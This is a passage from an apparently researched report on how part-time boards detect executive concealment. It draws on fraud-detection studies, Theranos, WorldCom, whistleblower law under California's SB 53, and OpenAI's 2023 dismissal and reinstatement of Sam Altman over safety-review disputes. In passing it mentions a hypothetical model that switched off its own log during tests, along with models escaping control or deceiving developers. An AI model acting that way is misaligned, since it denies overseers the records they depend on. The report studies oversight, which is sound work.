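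The results imply that about 51 of 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) were caught with serious errors in their published accounts, against 117 of 2,404 other companies (4.9%). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives 0.34, so about a third of such errors come to light in normal times. Other measures of misconduct gave detection rates between 29% and 52%. The study's best estimate is 33%, with a range of 24% to 45%. Combined with the number of known cases, that estimate implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

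The first assumption looks reasonable. On eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting, Andersen's clients had been no worse than other companies before the scandal, and the gap in detection disappeared in 2004–2006. The second is probably false, since some misconduct must have escaped even this scrutiny, which would make the true detection rate even lower. However, the true rate could be higher if new auditors were glad to call debatable judgements errors and blame them on Andersen.

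Nobody has a similar estimate for hidden safety problems. But the companies in this study had annual audits, a dedicated regulator and investors who could profit from exposing misconduct, and about two-thirds of it still went undetected. Part-time safety committees have less help, so they are unlikely to do much better.

### Tips, audits and time

For the newest large survey, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common source, exposed 15%, managers' routine reviews 13%, and external audits no more than 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. The survey has no separate category for frauds that a board discovered.

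The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees. Executives can override controls and are harder to question. Companies with a formal way to report suspicions found frauds after 11 months, compared with 17 at companies without one, though companies with one may also be better run. Automated monitoring of transactions and other surveillance typically found a fraud within six or seven months, faster than tips did. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be software that compares the log of tests staff ran with the list the committee received.

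Most of these cases were thefts from an employer, which differ from a chief executive's misleading account of a safety test. Someone alerted the board after the discovery in only 25% of cases, which is reasonable for minor frauds such as a clerk padding an expense claim. The survey is better evidence of how information travels inside organisations than of how often boards miss something important.

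### Theranos: a board that heard the warnings

Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Its board had reason to doubt the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, as early as 2008. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who later exposed the company, tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018). Two senior employees told a director that the revenue forecasts Holmes was giving the board were unrealistic, and the directors decided to replace her. Over about two hours, she admitted mistakes, promised to do better, and persuaded them to let her stay, and both employees were soon gone from the company.

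Holmes later recruited a board of famous people, few of whom knew anything about blood testing. They included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. Directors heard that the company's own devices worked, but it ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. James Mattis, a retired general on the board, testified at Holmes's trial in 2021 that he had believed the company was using its own technology. In 2014 Shultz's grandson Tyler, who had worked in the company's laboratory, told him that the tests were unreliable, but Shultz believed Holmes.

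Tyler Shultz and other former employees then talked to Carreyrou, whose first article appeared in October 2015, more than seven years after the first warning. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator, whose inspectors found serious failings.

The Theranos board was warned twice, and in 2008 it agreed to act. Both times, the directors weighed an employee's word against that of a founder they admired, and relied on their impression of her. A record of which machine had run which test would have been much harder for Holmes to explain away. By the end she also controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so even a board that believed the warnings would have struggled to remove her.

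### WorldCom: an internal audit that took a month

The telephone company WorldCom paid other networks to carry its calls. These "line costs" were its largest expense, and from 1999 its finance department made false entries to understate them. In 2001 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, began having staff record billions of dollars of them as investments. A company spreads the cost of an investment over several years, so this raised WorldCom's current profits.

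A special committee of WorldCom's board reported in 2003 that directors had received financial presentations about as detailed as a well-run board would expect. But the presentations put line costs at about 42% of revenue, when the true share was typically 50% or more. The false figure was plausible and steady from quarter to quarter, so it gave directors little reason to ask questions.

In late May 2002, WorldCom's head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, and her team began to find large entries that nobody could explain. They searched the accounting system themselves, partly at night to avoid attention. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked Cooper to postpone the audit until after the third quarter. She called the chair of the audit committee instead. Her team also questioned the controller, who admitted that he could not justify the entries. On 25 June the board dismissed Sullivan,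 and WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion of costs.

The concealment had lasted about three years, but it collapsed within a month once somebody with access to the ledger began to look. Cooper could prove her case with documents, so the directors didn't have to choose between her word and Sullivan's. But she reported to Sullivan for most purposes, which limited her independence, and her department had mostly reviewed operations rather than the published accounts. The board was lucky that she looked outside her usual area and then refused to wait.

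### When directors resign

A director who suspects trouble may leave rather than confront the chief executive, and outsiders can see the departure. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017) found that after an independent director left unexpectedly, companies had weaker profits and share returns and were more likely to correct their accounts or face a shareholder lawsuit. To test whether losing the director had caused the trouble, they looked at directors who had died. The results fitted better with the idea that directors who chose to leave had expected the trouble.

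Most directors leave for ordinary reasons, so one resignation is weak evidence of concealment. American rules require a listed company to disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how it is run, but a director can avoid this by citing other commitments. OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so outsiders would depend on what the director chose to say. A resignation also removes someone who could have voted for an investigation. A resignation helps more if the person leaving forces a disclosure first. The new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG did this in a case Dyck and colleagues studied, and he had another chief executive's job within a year.

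### What employees risk

Employees who exposed a fraud rarely fared well afterwards. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee, the whistleblower said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. One lived in five towns over the next ten years. In 37% of all employee cases, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. The whistleblowers had decided that speaking up was worth the risk, so employees who stayed silent may have expected even worse consequences.

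Auditors had a milder version of the same problem. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of those whose client's fraud came out in another way.

Money seems to change this. American law lets people who report fraud against the government collect 15% to 30% of whatever it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of the others. Only 17 of the 152 cases were in healthcare, so the exact gap is uncertain. Rewards did not seem to produce large numbers of baseless claims, since the study classed 37% of lawsuits in healthcare as frivolous, compared with 58% elsewhere.

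Job protection has a weaker record. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave employees of listed companies more protection against dismissal, and required audit committees to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Afterwards, the share of externally exposed frauds that employees revealed fell from 18% to 13%. This partly reflects auditors finding more, and the later figure represents only five cases out of 38. Still, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protection had encouraged anyone to speak up. Even if the law saves an employee's job, colleagues may be hostile and other companies may refuse to hire them.

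### The whistleblower rules in SB 53

California's frontier AI law relies mainly on the same two tools, job protection and an internal channel, and offers no reward. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include a model escaping control and hurting someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

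A safety tester would very probably qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law. A finance employee who notices a misleading slide in the board papers would not, and would have to rely on an older Californian law that protects people who report illegal conduct. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments to the AI law had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

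The law protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer has broken the law's rules on transparency, for example by failing to follow its own published safety framework.

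The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. If the employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report probably contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

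It is less clear whether the law protects someone who reports that executives are misleading their own board. The law bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but no court has settled whether a chief executive's remark to a safety committee counts. In the invented case of the model that switched off its log, the tester might also struggle to show that six switch-offs in a test posed a specific and substantial danger.

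### A channel that must reach directors

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. To do so, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

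This part of the law bears most directly on part-time overseers because it gives directors a source of information that executives may not lawfully withhold. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law overall but said that its recognition of the need for a secure channel was a step forward.

The channel has three weaknesses as a way to detect concealment. Directors may wait a quarter for a report, which is too long if the committee is about to vote on a release. Executives also see the report unless the employee accuses them, so a tester who merely flags a worrying result will alert the chief executive too. And the company runs the investigation, so directors may receive the complaint together with management's explanation of why it is mistaken.

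The rule also covers only the developer's own directors. Kolter is not one of them, though he should still receive the reports under OpenAI's restructuring terms. Anthropic's trustees are not directors either, so they would receive the reports only through the directors or under the company's voluntary policy.

### What is known about its use

No official count yet exists of how many people have used these protections. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of covered employees' reports each year. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Reports made through a company's internal channel may never leave the company.

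Former employees have also made disputes public through a lawsuit and an open letter. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the company in a California court, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. His concerns included discriminatory bias, which would not by itself meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made their case in an open letter.

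In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). If an employee's report helped start the case, the public may never learn of it. That secrecy protects the employee, but it also makes it hard for a hesitant colleague to find out whether speaking up has worked for anyone else.

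## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since described these events under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in April 2026.

The six-member board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were part-time members with no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

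### What the directors were not told

Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She had said this publicly by May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*), and she repeated it in video testimony. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, she said the news hadn't surprised her because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him.

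Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. She is a less neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

A public launch can't stay hidden for long, so not telling the board beforehand was a poor way to conceal anything. Altman may not have thought the product important enough to mention. Toner's lack of surprise is more worrying. The argument that a veto draws out information depends on overseers treating silence as a warning, and directors who are used to hearing very little have no reason to treat it that way.

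McCauley's testimony was broader, listing resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had joined the board in 2018 and was cautiously optimistic about its structure, but the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

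### Three disputes about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review models before release. Press reports and lawyers have tended to merge three complaints about the DSB that involve different models and different listeners.

The first concerns GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. If this is right, Altman made a false statement to the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account, which comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and is based on insiders' recollections.

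Another complaint concerns a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft gave Bing users an early version of GPT-4 before the DSB had finished reviewing it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, confirmed the episode in court. She said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable safety processes before its technology became more powerful. McCauley learned of the test when an employee pulled her aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

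Altman's silence about India was concealment only if he knew of the test when he briefed the board. If he did not, it was non-escalation. Microsoft had gone ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice and did not tell OpenAI's leaders at the time, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, which summarises the same investigation. But an OpenAI employee already had a name for the incident by the time of the briefing, so some of the company's staff knew about it.

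Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, did not need to go through the DSB. When Murati testified under oath, a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it. She answered "No", as Peters reported in *OpenAI's former CTO Mira Murati testifies Sam Altman lied about AI safety*. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and made sure the DSB reviewed the model anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*.

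Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim before the jury, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He described this to an expert on nonprofits as something he expected to prove, and the expert replied that no board should tolerate such conduct. Murati's testimony contradicts Molo's claim that there was no review, but it supports a narrower charge, that Altman misled an executive about a safety rule and that she discovered this by asking one more person.

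Each of these disputes depended on whether the DSB had reviewed or approved something, which the directors could have checked against records without judging whether anybody seemed honest. If the DSB had sent them a list of its decisions after every meeting, they could have checked Altman's claim about the three enhancements within minutes. Comparing that list with a list of models in use would have shown that the one in India had no approval.

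### Altman's outside interests

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Ownership of a fund is a verifiable fact that a yearly declaration of interests would normally reveal.

Altman's stake in the nuclear fusion company Helion is a much weaker example of concealment. He and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and did not vote on OpenAI's proposed deal to buy energy from it, as Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Zilis testified that the deal gave her a bad feeling because the technology was speculative. Musk's lawyers also raised Altman's stakes in the payments company Stripe and the chip company Cerebras at trial, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, but a stake can create a conflict of interest without being concealed.

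Farrow and Marantz also reported a private agreement from OpenAI's early years, under which Altman would resign as chief executive if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. All three confirmed it, though Brockman called it informal and said Altman had offered it unprompted. The directors were alarmed when they found out, because choosing and removing the chief executive was their job.

### Sutskever's memo

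By the autumn of 2023 the independent directors had complaints about Altman but no proof of a pattern. Then Sutskever, who unlike them worked with Altman every day, approached Toner. His October 2025 deposition, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, is the fullest sworn account of the information the board had.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, though he objected to calling this "planning" because removal had not been feasible earlier. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. Zilis, for example, left in 2023 after Musk started a competing company.

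The delay matters for any scheme that relies on insiders to warn overseers. A director who worked at the company believed its chief executive was lying, but he took no action for a year because he expected too few votes. A majority on the six-member board was four, so without the votes of Altman and Brockman, all four other directors had to agree.

After some discussions, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever produced a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also produced a second memo criticising Brockman.

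Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, in a self-deleting email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had checked very little of what she told him. In one passage, he claimed that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He did not ask Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute either. When asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it didn't occur to him. The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

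He admitted that he had been too sure about GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He now thought that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

The 52 pages contained many exhibits but drew on few witnesses. The screenshots were hard evidence of what people had written, but Murati had chosen which ones to pass on. The directors also heard from her directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Farrow and Marantz, who drew on Sutskever's memos, found no single decisive document in them. They describe a series of alleged deceptions, such as offering two people the same job, each of which a reader might dismiss.

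Two of the four directors also had personal reasons to be wary of Altman. As one example of Altman lying, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. This doesn't make the complaints false, but it gave Altman's allies an easy alternative explanation for the dismissal.

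### From the vote to the return

The dates below come from Field's reporting, Sutskever's deposition and OpenAI's own announcements.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | Murati sets out her criticisms of Altman's management in a document that she apparently shares with him. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT. |
| October 2023 | Toner publishes her article, and Sutskever and Altman discuss whether she should leave the board. |
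| Thursday 16 November 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner sign a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. |
| Friday 17 November | The board announces the decision and removes Brockman as chair. Brockman resigns from the company within hours. |
| Saturday 18 or Sunday 19 November | The directors briefly discuss a merger with Anthropic. |
| Sunday 19 November | The board says publicly that it stands by its decision. That night it replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. |
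| Monday 20 November | Sutskever signs the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. Microsoft has by now announced that it is hiring Altman and Brockman. |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board decides to rehire both men. |
| 8 December | A committee of the new board hires the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. |
| March 2024 | WilmerHale finishes its review, and Altman rejoins the board. |

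### Why the decision did not last

The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no example. Employees who had worked with Altman for years had to decide whether to believe four people, three of whom they rarely saw. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and that he did not think Toner came to every meeting in person.

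At OpenAI, as at the companies Cornelli and colleagues studied, directors' impressions of the chief executive could persuade other directors but not people outside the boardroom. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman without a shareholder vote, but in practice they needed the support of the staff and Microsoft. Their complaint was about a pattern in Altman's behavior, which took 52 pages to describe and was hard to summarize in a press release.

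The directors could have published an example or two, but any good one might have exposed Murati as the source. They had also chosen her as Altman's successor without securing her support. They were relying on her to vouch for them, while she was waiting for them to give a reason she could defend. According to Toner, Murati told them she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner said in court that Murati had a pivotal role in making it legitimate, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

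Toner said Murati was "remarkably passive" after the announcement and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the board had helped cause the dismissal. Murati was passive only towards the board, though. In messages that weekend, she mentioned that she had rehired Altman while interim chief executive. She exchanged 78 texts with him between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and told him she was "hoping Satya can help undo this", meaning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Her name came first on the employees' letter.

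More than 750 employees signed the letter within days. They threatened to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, and complained about the process the board had followed. Microsoft made the threat credible by offering to hire every OpenAI employee. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and on the Friday Nadella had said he was committed "to Mira and the team", as Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. But over the weekend he took Altman's side.

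Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was worth $29 billion in April 2023, and by September it was exploring a sale of existing shares that would value it at $80 billion to $90 billion. Employees who held equity had reason to fear that the sale would collapse if Altman left. Nobody has measured how much this influenced them, and they could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or fear for their work. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. His stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

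Sutskever had wrongly expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. He said in court that he then changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. After he signed the employees' letter, the board still had a majority for the dismissal, because Altman and Brockman were gone and three of the four remaining directors supported it. But it had lost the support of the only remaining director who worked at OpenAI, who had also written the case against Altman.

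The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible statement of her duty, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a business, but it was a poor way to win over people whose jobs were at risk. Sutskever thought she could be right in some extreme circumstances, but definitely not in these.

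The merger talks with Anthropic can't have reassured anyone who learned of them. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that the other directors, especially Toner, were much more open to a merger than he was, and that practical obstacles quickly ended the idea. Mowshowitz noted in a commentary on the deposition that Toner disputes this account and says the talks had nothing to do with the dismissal.

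The directors gained some concessions in return for reinstating Altman. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him, and Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer, according to OpenAI. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat, and the new directors promised an independent review. When the review ended, the board announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for staff. Campbell testified that she had worried at the time that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

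### Altman's account and the WilmerHale review

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He has also said that he at first meant to accept the dismissal and that others fought it. The evidence is mixed. He texted Murati early on the Monday that he was still willing to walk away if it helped. But he told Farrow and Marantz that he had set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house, and that his phone records showed more than 12 hours of calls a day.

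Murati's testimony partly supports Altman. She said her concerns about him had been "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She also wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). But she also testified that he had at times been deceptive with her and others. She may have thought that he misled colleagues and that the company was still better off keeping him.

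WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal. The directors were not acting on worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast OpenAI was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
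- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors acted on a shortened timetable. They gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and did not let Altman answer their concerns.
- They expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

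Taylor added that the old board had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

The criticism of the process is hard to dispute, because Sutskever agrees with it. The announcement described a "deliberative review process", but he testified that the process was rushed, which he attributed to the directors' inexperience in board matters. The directors could not ask Altman about their concerns without alerting him to them. But they could have asked Kwon or the DSB about particular facts as part of ordinary oversight, or put Altman on leave while someone independent investigated the rest.

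The finding about safety supports Altman less than it appears to. A director may believe that a model is harmless and still object to the lack of candour of a chief executive who misreports whether it passed a review. Such misreporting could leave a safety board unable to supervise the next model, which may not be harmless. The published summary does not say whether Altman misled the directors, and conduct that did not "mandate" his removal could still have justified it.

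The review itself is also open to doubt. Taylor and Summers, who commissioned it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever said he had no reason to question their independence. WilmerHale released no full report. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what had happened concerned her more than anything else in the affair. The summary is good evidence of what the new board was willing to endorse, but outsiders can't check it against the 30,000 documents.

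### What Musk v. Altman decided

Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He asked for Altman's removal and for $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity. The 2023 dismissal was used as evidence about Altman's character and how well the nonprofit supervised the company.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to conclude, unanimously, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The court also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Because the jurors decided the case on the deadline, they did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him, Law360 noted. PBS's *Jury throws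 out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported that Musk vowed to appeal.

The court therefore made no finding on whether Altman lied to his board, and neither the verdict nor the testimony settles the question.

The testimony is still better evidence than the earlier anonymous accounts. Witnesses risked prosecution if they lied, and OpenAI's lawyers could question them. But most had a personal stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, Murati had founded another AI company, and Altman was defending his job. Sutskever's evidence against Altman deserves extra weight because it went against his own interest. He held billions of dollars in OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

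### What a single case can establish

OpenAI's part-time directors found out that they were not being told everything, and they dismissed Altman for it, even though he was a famous and successful founder and the company's value had roughly tripled that year. The case shows that part-time boards can learn things executives have not told them and act on what they learn. But the directors found out by luck, from social media, an employee after a meeting, and a colleague who had waited a year to come forward. They also did little to establish facts that others could check, which hurt them most after the vote, when they had to convince staff and investors who had not read the memo.

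We can't tell from this case which mistake was decisive. The directors gave no example, picked a successor who would not defend them, told Microsoft too late to win it over, and acted while employees were waiting for a share sale. Any of these might have been enough to undo the dismissal, or Altman might have returned even if the directors had avoided them all. Mowshowitz thinks they would have won if they had explained themselves from the start, which is plausible but can't be tested.

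The case also can't show how often boards succeed, because outsiders are unlikely to hear of a board that confronts a chief executive with a false statement and receives an apology and better reports from then on. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI's directors went from private suspicion to the most drastic measure available without trying anything in between. The present safety committee, by contrast, has delayed models without dismissing anyone, as Zico Kolter testified at the same trial.

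## What happens to companies, executives and directors after a dismissal

Altman returned within days, so nobody can tell how OpenAI would have fared without him. Researchers have followed hundreds of other companies for years after a dismissal, but most of those boards removed a chief executive whose results were poor. The findings are therefore an imperfect guide to a dispute about candour.

### Better managers or better luck

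Boards tend to dismiss chief executives after an especially bad year, which is usually due partly to bad luck. Results therefore tend to improve afterwards even if the successor is no better, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Suppose a company earns 8% on its assets in a normal year under its chief executive, but bad luck cuts one year's return to 3%. The board dismisses the executive and hires someone equally able. The next year's return will be 8% on average, so the successor will appear to have added 5 points. In general,

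expected change in return = (successor's ability − predecessor's ability) − last year's luck

In the example, the abilities cancel out and last year's luck was −5, so the expected change is +5.

*Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2002) studied 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, and classified 16% of them as forced. It compared each company with others, nearly always in the same industry, that had done about as badly in the year before the change. If bad luck explained the poor results, the matched companies should recover just as much, so any further improvement is evidence of better management.

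The table shows the average change in operating return on assets, in percentage points, from the year before the departure to three years after it.

| Measure | Dismissals | Voluntary departures |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own return | +1.1 | −0.5 |
| Compared with its industry | +1.1 | No significant change |
| Compared with matched companies | +1.3 | +0.9 |

After a dismissal, the company's return improved slightly more when measured against its matched group than on its own, which implies that the matched companies' returns fell a little. The new chief executives therefore did not benefit from a general rebound. Huson and colleagues conclude that the new managers were better. They reject the "scapegoat" theory, in which executives are about equally able and boards dismiss the unlucky ones to keep the others working hard.

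That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The median company that dismissed its chief executive showed no significant gain over its matched group, so a minority of companies may account for the average gain. Companies also gained almost as much after voluntary departures as after dismissals, and the study found no reliable difference between the two. The final version by Huson and colleagues, published in 2004, reports larger improvements at companies with more outside directors and at those that hired a chief executive from outside.

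Share prices rose by an average of 0.34% relative to the market over two days when companies announced a change of leader. This figure includes voluntary departures. Larger rises tended to come before larger improvements in results, so investors seem to have had some idea of which changes would help. Earlier studies had found rises, falls and no effect. They disagree partly because investors learn from a dismissal both that the company will have a new leader and that its directors think something is wrong. If the share price fell after a board dismissed someone for lack of candour, that would not prove the directors mistaken, because investors might be hearing about the problem for the first time.

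A chief executive's death gives a cleaner measure of their worth than a dismissal does, because the board doesn't choose when it happens. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) found that many deaths moved the share price sharply, some up and some down, and that these movements predicted later performance. A preliminary version from 2016 reported large losses after most sudden deaths, especially when the chief executive was young and new to the job. For investors, the dismissal of an admired chief executive could be more like one of these deaths than like the removal of a failing manager.

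### Having a successor ready

Companies with a succession plan seem to lose less when they dismiss an executive. *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?* (Celentano and Mello, 2024) covers 1,050 dismissals at American companies between 1998 and 2018, and identifies plans from mentions in the companies' filings. In the year of the dismissal, return on assets was about 5 percentage points below the industry average at companies without a plan, and about 2 points below at companies with one. Returns stayed significantly below average for the next five years at companies without a plan, and for one year at companies with one.

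A smoother handover can explain only part of this difference. The decline from the year before the dismissal was 2.6 points at companies without a plan and 1.7 points at those with one, so roughly two of the three points separating the groups existed before the dismissal. Celentano and Mello think that boards with a successor in mind act sooner, before results get so bad. Well-run companies may also be more likely to have a plan, and Celentano and Mello warn that their comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

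Among companies with a plan, those that promoted an insider fell 1.3 points below their industry's average, and those that hired an outsider fell 2.8 points below it. With only 197 insiders and 107 outsiders, this difference could be due to chance. Huson and colleagues, by contrast, found larger improvements under outsiders, perhaps because boards look outside when a company needs a new direction. A safety board that objects to a chief executive's lack of candour, but not to the company's strategy, has less need of an outsider. But an insider may have helped with the concealment or, like Mira Murati, may not want the job on the board's terms.

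Many boards plan badly for succession or not at all. *CEO succession roulette* (2022) cites a 2014 survey in which directors said only 17% of companies were effective at succession planning. Celentano and Mello estimate that boards behave as if adopting a plan would cost 4% of the company's assets, even though profits did not noticeably fall when companies adopted one. They suggest that directors avoid planning mostly for personal reasons, because it takes unpaid effort and the chief executive may see it as a threat. Starting to plan would be particularly difficult for directors who already suspect concealment, since a sudden interest in successors could alert the person they suspect.

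### What executives lose

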